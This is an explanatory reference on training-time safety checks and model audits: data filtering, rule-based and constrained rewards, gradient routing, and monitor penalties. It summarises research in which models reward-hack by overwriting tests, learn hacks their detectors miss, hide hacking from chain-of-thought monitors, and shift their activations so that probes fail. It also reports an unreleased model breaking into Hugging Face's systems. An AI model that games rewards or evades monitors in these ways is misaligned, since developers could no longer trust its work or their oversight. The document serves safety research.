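# Checks during AI training and audits of the finished model: what each catches, costs and leaves open

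## Where checks can sit between training and release

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and runs an automatic procedure that adjusts them a little at a time over a very large number of examples and exercises. No specification lists in advance what the model will do, so the developer has to look for faults. It can look during training, when it can still change what the model learns or stop the run, or it can wait until the weights are final and examine the result. Large developers tend to do some of both. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditing that tries to bring out bad behaviour.

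### The stages of making a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, but at the end of this stage it only continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions or following instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning gives it that habit. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on new data. Here the new data are examples of good answers written by people or other models, and the model learns to imitate these examples.

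In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks without being given the right answers. A scorer rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that earned a higher score, or reward, more likely. The scorer may be a set of automatic tests, a person, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Then the developer releases the model, which can mean several things. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts designing, training, fine-tuning and safeguarding a system as development, and either releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. By that definition, a developer whose own engineers use a new model at work has deployed it, even if no customer has seen it. Outside users may reach the model through the developer's servers, in which case the developer keeps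 the weights, or they may download the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can then train further. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a hosted model too. Either kind of further training changes the weights, so the model in use differs somewhat from the one the developer checked.

The stages do not always run once and in order, because a finished model can be trained again. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

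### One turn of the training loop

Every stage of training repeats the same cycle, the training loop. In RL one turn goes like this. The model receives a task and produces an output. The scorer turns the output into a number. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and strength of the small change that would make this output more probable. Finally the algorithm moves all the weights a small step, along the gradient if the output scored well and against it if the output scored badly. In its simplest form the rule is:

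new weights = old weights + η × A × ∇ log p(output | task)

Here p(output | task) is the probability the model gave to its output, ∇ is the gradient and η is the step size. A is the advantage, which is the reward minus the model's usual reward on such a task. The next turn of the loop starts from the new weights. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning run the same loop with a simpler score, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

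The rule refers only to the reward, which can differ from what the developer wanted. Suppose a coding model learns by RL to fix faulty programs. Each task consists of a program with a fault in it and a set of tests, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The developer wants a working program, but code can pass the tests by returning the expected answers without fixing the fault. This is a case of reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as finding ways to receive high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome.

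Suppose the model tries one task eight times, earning a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Two attempts repair the program, one passes by a hack, and five fail, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. If the algorithm uses this average as its baseline, each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure has an advantage of −0.375, so training reinforces the hack as much as each honest repair. If hacks are also easier to find than repairs, they will probably replace them over many rounds of training.

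### Three checks inside the loop and one after it

An in-loop check is one the developer applies while the weights are still changing. It can be shaping, monitoring or a gate. Shaping alters the data, the reward or the weight update, and so changes what the model learns. Monitoring tracks the run and raises alerts without feeding anything into the reward. A gate is a point at which training may not continue until somebody has produced specified evidence. An audit examines the model after training is over, to decide whether and how anyone may use it.

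For the coding model the four would work out roughly as follows:

- With shaping, the developer would take the reward away from attempts that pass by a hack.
- With monitoring, staff would receive an alert when hacks appear among the attempts or become more frequent.
- With a gate, the run would stop at an agreed point until staff had shown that hacks were rarer than an agreed limit.
- With an audit, testers would give the finished model new tasks with tests it had never met, and the developer would decide on release from the results.

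The same tool can serve in all four places. Suppose the developer has a detector, which is any tool that scores a model or its output for signs of a fault. In this example, it is a second model that reads each piece of code and estimates whether the code really repairs the program. If the detector's score is part of the reward, it changes the weights. If the score only goes to a screen that staff watch, it informs them without changing the weights. A written rule can also make permission to continue training, or to release the model, depend on the score. A check's strengths and weaknesses depend mostly on which of these uses the developer chooses, and much less on how the detector works internally.

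If the detector catches the hack among the eight attempts and sets its reward to 0, the average reward falls to 0.25. The two honest repairs then have an advantage of +0.75 each, and the hack has one of −0.25, the same as a failure, so the model learns to do less of it. If the verdict had gone only to the staff, the hack would have kept its advantage of +0.625, and the model would have gone on learning it while people read about it. But when the verdict enters the reward, the model can learn to satisfy the detector just as it learned to satisfy the tests, and a hack that the detector misses still earns the full reward.

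In practice, these categories overlap. Staff who read an alert may rewrite the reward the same afternoon, so monitoring can still change the weights, though more slowly and through staff decisions. An alarm can also stop a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed alert system that would do this and call a staff member. The alarm in such a system is monitoring, while any requirement that someone produce specified evidence before the run restarts is a gate.

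### Testing a model partway through its training

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run, if only to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. Each checkpoint is a working model, so staff can run much the same tests on it as on a finished one.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, its public policy on dangerous capabilities, in 2023. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from it that promised evaluations of all frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute is the amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI also reports, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that it worked with more than 100 external testers before it launched GPT-4o, and that they had snapshots from different stages of training for several months before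 deployment.

A checkpoint test is a gate if the training run can't continue until the test returns a result that the developer specified beforehand. If training continues during the test and a bad result leads to a meeting, the test is monitoring.

A developer has more options after a failed gate than after a failed audit. It can return to an earlier checkpoint, correct the reward and train again from there, so the coding model doesn't spend the second half of the run getting better at its hacks. After a failed audit, the developer can withhold the model, restrict its use or resume training, but a model trained further needs another audit. However, training continues after a gate is passed, so the coding model may show no hacks at the checkpoint and learn one a day later.

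The spacing of the tests therefore matters, and a doubling rule spaces them awkwardly because the gaps grow as the run goes on. Just before a test is due, nearly half of all the computing used so far has taken place since the last one. The amount of computing is also an unreliable guide to when new abilities appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) itself notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed.

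### High and Critical: when the policy demands safeguards

How early a developer must have its safeguards ready is a policy choice, and the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes that choice explicitly. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, while Critical requires a capability such as finding unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and building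 working exploits for them with no human involved.

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, but during development it needs only appropriate security controls. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The main decision at High therefore comes at the end of training, when an audit would take place, while Critical adds a check before training can continue.

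The reasoning behind this seems to be based on who could do the harm and when. People who want to misuse a model must wait for its release or steal it, so safeguards against users can wait too, provided that security holds. A model that can break into hardened systems by itself could do damage from the developer's own network, and the framework names OpenAI's infrastructure among the possible targets at the Critical level. Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for early safeguards. An audit just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

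High's requirements don't apply only at release, however, and they vary by area. For cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

The Critical rule works only if someone notices that the model has crossed the threshold and someone is willing to stop. The model may cross it in the middle of a run, and OpenAI commits to testing capabilities during development as well as before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, only makes recommendations, which the company's top leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

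The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the second version better structured than the first, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force, because a release check is hard to fail if it doesn't state the standard of evidence required. OpenAI has also said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

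The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the policy, but no third version seems to have come out by early December. In the same weeks as the announcement, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run to gather more evidence of alignment. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated OpenAI's model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, still under the existing framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties in California and the European Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

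Other developers' policies call for a halt at different points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight state conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft state both. Naver, Amazon and xAI state conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere states neither. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

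OpenAI has since argued that the whole industry should take the same approach. According to Ziua News' *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale* (2026), the company proposed on 30 November that every leading developer should pass certain capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants common rules so that a company that waits does not lose ground to one that carries on.

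## Rules built into the data, the reward and the weight update

A shaping rule can remove material before the model learns from it, change the reward for an attempt, or restrict which weights an example can update.

### Filtering the training data

A data filter removes text that fits a definition of unwanted material, and the developer trains the model as usual on what remains. Developers hope that a model can't use knowledge it never acquired. They were filtering web text well before 2025, mainly to reduce abusive and obscene language. More recently, researchers have applied filtering to dangerous knowledge.

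*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, meant to keep out biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany knowledge useful for weapons. The filter first searches each document for words on a list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Any document with fewer than two of these words stays in the training data. This step takes little compute and cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter drops any document whose estimate is above a threshold.

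The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When a model had to rate each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on the filtered data did about as well as chance. Filtering also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though less than a competing method that works on the finished model. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

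A filter can remove harmless text (a false positive) or let unwanted text through (a miss). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Suppose a filter with these rates screened 100 million documents, of which 100,000 were unwanted. It would remove about 223,000 documents, including about 125,000 harmless ones, and 2,000 unwanted documents would still reach the model.

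A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more of the rest. How low to set it depends on how much leftover text is enough to teach the model, and the evidence is mixed. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that holds generally, larger models need more accurate filters. But that research concerns text written to corrupt a model, so it may not carry over to ordinary biology papers that a classifier missed. Rathi and Radford (2026) are more optimistic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer sets a low threshold and trains with enough computing power.

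Rathi and Radford also question whether the document is the right unit to filter, since unwanted material is often a few words on an otherwise harmless page. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English pages that quoted it. So they trained a classifier to label individual tokens. The developer can let the model read a flagged token without training it to predict that token, or can replace the token with a blank placeholder.

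The researchers tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. A token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights, trained with placeholders, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

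In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against one worry about filtering, that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise a dangerous question and refuse it. Earlier studies of toxic language had found signs of that problem.

Even with a perfect classifier, the remaining text can still teach part of the unwanted subject. A model trained on a lot of biology will learn some medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to counter this by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on these documents with the sign reversed, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, this raised the loss (the error in prediction) on medical exam answers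 by 4.09 over an unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 1.27. The loss on biology rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 under filtering alone, and the loss on general text barely changed. The method also made it much slower to restore medical knowledge by fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false statements about the dangerous biology into the last part of training, with less success. They expected the errors to displace any accurate knowledge left in the model, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess well.

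Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt, however good the classifier is. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it without difficulty. A model that can search the web could therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

Developers already filter training data but publish little about their filters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from biology. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the training data of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The published filters for general language models can be much less specific. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions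 filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

### Turning written rules into a score

Filtering pretraining text does little to prevent reward hacking, because a model can find a hack by trial and error even if no document described one. For behaviour like this, the developer can put the rule into the reward instead.

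Later methods follow the pattern of two from before 2025. One is Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, which starts from a list of written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit these principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses its scores as the reward in RL.

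OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it passes judgement on the user. A second model, the grader, estimates the probability p that each statement is true. Each estimate has a weight w, and the weighted estimates are added to the ordinary reward:

reward = task reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

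For the coding model in the earlier example, one statement could be "the code returns stored answers", with a weight of −1. A hack that passes the tests earns 1, but if the grader is 90% sure it is a hack, the total drops to 0.1. If the model writes the same hack in a form that makes the grader only 20% sure, the total is 0.8. An honest repair that the grader thinks is 10% likely to be a hack gets 0.9. RL would then reinforce the disguised hack almost as much as the repair.

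These rules are easy to change, since the developer can edit a sentence or a weight instead of collecting thousands of new human judgements. The result still depends on how accurately the grader interprets the text, and the weights are partly guesswork. Breaking a rule still yields a higher reward if its weight is too small, and the model may learn to avoid anything that resembles a violation if the weight is too large.

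### Constrained RL: setting a budget for bad behaviour

With constrained RL, the developer sets a limit on bad behaviour and the algorithm finds the penalty weight that keeps the model within it, so the developer doesn't have to guess the weight. The mathematics is older than language models, and in 2023 a method called Safe RLHF applied it to them, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

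Let J_R be the expected reward and J_C the expected cost, where an attempt costs 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses a limit d, and the aim is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

In practice the algorithm maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where λ is the penalty weight, and adjusts λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the step size for λ, separate from the step size for the model's weights. When the cost is over the limit, λ rises and the penalty for breaking the rule grows. When the cost is under the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

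Suppose the developer tolerates hacks in 5% of attempts, so d = 0.05, and sets η = 2. The penalty weight starts at zero, and staff measure the cost in three successive rounds:

| Measured cost | Excess over the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the third round the cost equals the limit, so λ does not change. The penalty has to remain because the hacks would probably come back without it. If the cost then fell to 0.02, λ would drop to 0.24. The algorithm limits hacks but does not push them down to zero.

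Even with a penalty of 0.3, training can still reinforce a hack, though less than a repair. In the earlier example of eight attempts, with two repairs, one hack and five failures, the hack now gets a reward of 0.7 and the average is about 0.34. The hack therefore has an advantage of about +0.36, compared with about +0.66 for each repair. If the mix of attempts stayed the same, λ would have to exceed about 0.71 to make the hack's advantage negative. A lower λ can be enough in a real run if repairs increase faster than hacks and displace them.

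If training ends with the constraint satisfied, the developer knows only that the average measured cost on the training tasks is at most 0.05. A model can meet this limit and still hack every time on one kind of task, provided that kind makes up no more than 5% of the training set. Tasks of that kind may be much more common among users. And if the detector that measures the cost catches only half of the hacks, a measured cost of 0.05 means a real cost of 0.10. The real cost could rise further if the model shifts to hacks the detector misses, because the measured cost then falls and the algorithm lowers the penalty.

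### The case for limits outside the reward

Some researchers conclude that important rules should not be part of the reward. Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC* that finite penalties can't generally replace hard limits on what an AI system does while it runs. If an action brings a reward of 11 and a penalty of 10, a system that maximises reward will take it, but a hard limit would block the action however large the reward.

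Besanson's alternative is for systems that act through software tools. The developer writes each rule as an explicit check, and the software around the model runs the check before or during every action it applies to. In a simulated purchasing task, no action broke a hard limit as long as the checks described the forbidden actions exactly. When Besanson made the checks less accurate or let them sometimes fail, violations rose with the error rate. Blocking a forbidden action therefore depends on detecting it, just as penalizing it does. The simulation was simple, and Besanson presents it as a test of the mechanism and makes no claims about real purchasing.

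Constrained RL partly addresses the problem that a model may accept a penalty in exchange for more reward, because the penalty weight λ keeps rising for as long as measured violations exceed the limit. This doesn't help once the violations stop showing up in the measurement. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this failure in a model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number, using each number once. It wrote a solution together with a test, and earned the full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by dropping the rule against using a number twice, or by swapping in an easier problem. The detector recognised only the first kind of cheating.

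Without any check, the model learned to write empty tests on most attempts. A penalty for flagged attempts stopped the empty tests completely, but the model then learned to drop the rule about repeated numbers on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone who relied on the detector would have thought the model was honest. But the researchers chose a setting in which penalties fail and didn't measure how often this happens in real training.

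The objection to outside limits is that they leave the model unchanged. Besanson likewise describes the checks as control over the course of events, as opposed to control over the policy that produces the actions. If software blocks a coding model from overwriting its tests, the model may still try, and may succeed in a setting without the block. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads the weights decides whether to keep the checks. But if the block also operates during training, the forbidden attempt earns no reward, so the model can learn to avoid it, and the limit in effect becomes part of the reward again.

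The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a developer can state a limit exactly, such as a ban on writing to certain files, a block outside the model is more dependable than any penalty. "Do not cheat" can't be written as such a block, so the developer has to address tendencies like cheating by changing what the model learns.

### Confining what the model learns to removable parts

The third place for a rule is the weight update itself. Gradient routing lets the model learn from the unwanted material but controls where in the network the learning goes, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. The update rule from the start of this reference needs only one more factor, m, which is 1 for a weight that the current example may change and 0 for every other weight:

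new weights = old weights + η × m × A × ∇ log p(output | task)

In pretraining the same factor multiplies the ordinary gradient. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. Their RL test used a network of only 273,000 weights on a five-by-five grid. Later experiments used language models and, by October 2026, models with tens of billions of weights.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version for pretraining called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier labels as unwanted changes only the reserved part. They switch the reserved part off for some clearly harmless text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network. When training ends, they set the reserved weights to zero.

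The main attraction of masking is that it limits what the finished model retains from documents that the labelling misses. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. Under masking, the reserved part of the model has already specialised in the subject, so a missed document tends to change mostly that part, which the developer then deletes. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the model kept about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With real labelling errors, in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge. Masking slowed general learning by 5 or 6%.

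In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which was a harmless stand-in for private code. A developer could then give a hospital the model with the virology module and give the public one without any of the modules. The method did about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and clearly better when only half the data was labelled. In the half-labelled case, the model with its modules removed was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. It still retained a lot of knowledge of those subjects. The researchers also warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

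Both of these methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge out of models that already had it. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their procedure, REX, goes as follows:

1. Find the experts that the router uses more for dangerous text than for general text, and add copies of them to the model, eight in each layer. Scale down the originals, so that they compete less with the copies.
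2. Continue training. Dangerous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones and runs with the new ones switched off. Two extra terms in the loss teach the router to send dangerous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
3. Remove the new experts, and use a separate unlearning method to scramble what the remaining network still holds about the subject.

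The researchers could then put the new experts back to get a full version for authorised users. They tested both versions on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%, and on a broad test of general knowledge. The scores below are percentages and come from before any further fine-tuning:

| Model and subject | Hazardous questions: original | With new experts | Without them | General knowledge: with | Without |
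|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

Deleting the new experts removes most of the hazardous knowledge but little general knowledge, and the removal held up better under ordinary fine-tuning than nine competing methods did. Confinement explains only part of the low scores. On Intern-S2, before the unlearning step, removing the new biology experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of old experts at random left it at 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the knowledge. The unlearning step accounted for the larger drop,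 from 64.3% to 29.6%. As a side effect, the Gemma 4 version without cybersecurity experts scored 53.6% on school mathematics problems, down from 71.4% for the original model, although further fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

Ward and colleagues applied the same idea to reward hacking. In their method, GRAFT, the model gets two sets of extra weights, one to keep and one to delete. An attempt that the detector flags keeps its full reward but changes only the deletable set. Other attempts change both sets. Meanwhile, the model practises separate coding problems with the deletable set switched off, so that it learns to work without that set. Because the detector never affects the reward, the model gets no extra reward for avoiding detection.

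In the number game, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts with both sets of weights in place. After the researchers deleted the deletable set, cheating of all kinds fell nearly to zero. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. When the researchers trained the model without using the detector to direct the learning and then deleted the same set, it still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

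This also removed the kinds of cheating that the detector couldn't catch. They never became common in this experiment, because the model was already earning full rewards from empty tests and other tricks couldn't have earned it more. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the smaller experiments the model used undetectable hacks throughout training and the method still reduced them. The researchers suggest that the deletable weights absorb part of what the model learns from those hacks, but call their evidence for this weak.

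They also tried a version without RL, training a model with 32 billion weights on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it never did. The model before this training cheated on roughly 30%, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings. Without the instruction to cheat, most of the methods they compared led to little cheating, and the differences between them were unclear. Each result comes from a single training run, and a model that ignores such an instruction isn't necessarily better, as the researchers point out.

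A model trained with GRAFT often learns the intended task less well than one trained with a penalty. Some useful skill can end up in the weights that the developer deletes. If the model starts to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest attempts for training to reinforce. The RL experiments used simple detectors with known blind spots, so it is still unknown how GRAFT would work with a language model as the detector, which a developer would be more likely to use.

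## Training on a detector or keeping it for the audit

A developer with a good detector for reward hacking can add its verdict to the reward or save it for the audit, but doing both with the same detector is hard. In the earlier number game, a penalty for flagged attempts led the model to cheat in a way that the detector missed. A clean verdict from that detector in an audit would then have been very weak evidence that the model wasn't cheating.

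With the detector in the reward, each attempt earns

R − βm

where R is the task reward, m is the detector's score (higher for more suspicious attempts) and β sets the size of the penalty. A coding model that already passes its tests can raise this total only by lowering m. It can behave better, which here means repairing the program, or it can lower m alone, by hacking in a form that the detector scores as harmless.

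The average score over many attempts doesn't distinguish the two. Let h be the share of attempts that are hacks, a the average score of a hack and b the average score of everything else:

average m = h × a + (1 − h) × b

Suppose the model hacks on 40% of attempts, hacks score 0.9 and other attempts score 0.1. The average is 0.42. It would fall to 0.1 if the model stopped hacking, or if the model hacked just as often but its hacks also scored 0.1. To find out which happened, the developer needs other evidence, such as tests not used in training.

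Researchers call the second outcome "evasion". They use "obfuscation" when the signs of misbehaviour disappear from the model's reasoning or internal activity but the misbehaviour continues. They also tend to call any detector a "monitor", even one whose output is used to calculate the reward.

### Penalising the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model that is about to hack often mentions it there, so a developer might want to penalise such mentions.

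Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried training on a detector in their 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, they trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. When the second model's verdict was part of the reward, the trained model still learned to hack, but its chain of thought no longer made the hacks obvious.

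Josh Levy pointed out in a comment on this experiment that the design made evasion easy. The detector could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to keep the hack out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had restricted the detector on purpose, to study the effect on the chain of thought by itself. Levy thinks that if the detector had also seen the actions, honest solutions might have been easier to learn than hiding the hack in both places. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

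Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict when this kind of penalty backfires. They split the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts conflict if producing the highest-reward output requires reasoning that the chain-of-thought part penalises. A penalty for mentioning hacks conflicts with a task reward that can be earned by hacking, while a bonus for clear writing probably doesn't. In their experiments, training with conflicting parts made the chain of thought less useful for oversight, though such rewards were also hard to optimise.

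One response, which OpenAI proposed after its experiment, is to let the detector read only the final output. Jacob Drori and colleagues tested this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) and found that the chain of thought can still become misleading, for two reasons. The first is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

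The second reason follows from the weight update. An attempt consists of a chain of thought c and then an output y, and its log-probability is a sum:

log p(c, y | task) = log p(c | task) + log p(y | c, task)

The advantage A multiplies the gradient of both terms, even if the detector only read y. Suppose our coding model writes harmless-looking code more often after harmless-looking reasoning. The attempts that avoid the penalty will then tend to contain such reasoning, and training will reinforce it along with the code. Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem, and these remedies gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than ordinary training did.

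### Accurate detectors that failed during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies what keeps a detector effective when a model trains against it. The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, without a chain of thought. In the main task, the model solved programming problems and earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could also earn the full reward by overwriting the tests. The model found this loophole in every run without a detector, although it had not been prompted or fine-tuned to do so. The researchers repeated each condition ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

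They tried two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on data from other tasks. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that read the answer. Its instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention this loophole. They set both to flag about 5% of harmless attempts and penalized the model for each flag.

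Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems honestly than they had before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe did slightly worse than before training.

The probe failed in two stages. At first the model exploited mistakes that the probe had been making from the start. The activations shifted only after hacking had taken over, so that the probe scored the trained model's activations lower than the original model's on the same text. This second stage is worse for an audit because other tools that read activations may also stop working, and the model's answers would not reveal it. Earlier work had found such shifts when training directly minimised a loss that included the probe's score, but here an ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to cause them.

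The model changed how it presented its hacks when it was trained with the judge. One feature associated with hacks the judge missed appeared in 5% of hacks in runs without a detector and 29% in runs with the judge. Each such feature on its own was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so a single blind spot is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Why a less accurate detector did better

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that a model can't learn to fool, because their mistakes follow no pattern. They knew the loophole, so they had the true labels, and they flipped some at random until the labels were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training.

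An imperfect detector can still make hacking less rewarding than honest attempts. Assume that a flag subtracts 3 points. A hack that compiles and passes earns 3.5, but a 90% accurate detector removes 2.7 of that on average, leaving 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, less about 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. Honest attempts continue to earn more reward because the model can't find a kind of hack that gets flagged less often.

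By the same calculation, a detector with random errors has to be right about 82.5% of the time before honest attempts earn more reward than hacks. The 70% version falls short. It still did no worse than the real detectors, but most runs with those detectors had ended in hacking.

Developers can't build the simulated detectors, because these start from the right answers. But the simulations show that accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in training. The researchers saw the same when they compared four language models as judges. All four were about equally accurate beforehand, but the model being trained solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly after training against the best judge, GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against the original judge. The stronger judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before it answered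 helped one judge and hurt another.

### What makes honesty more likely

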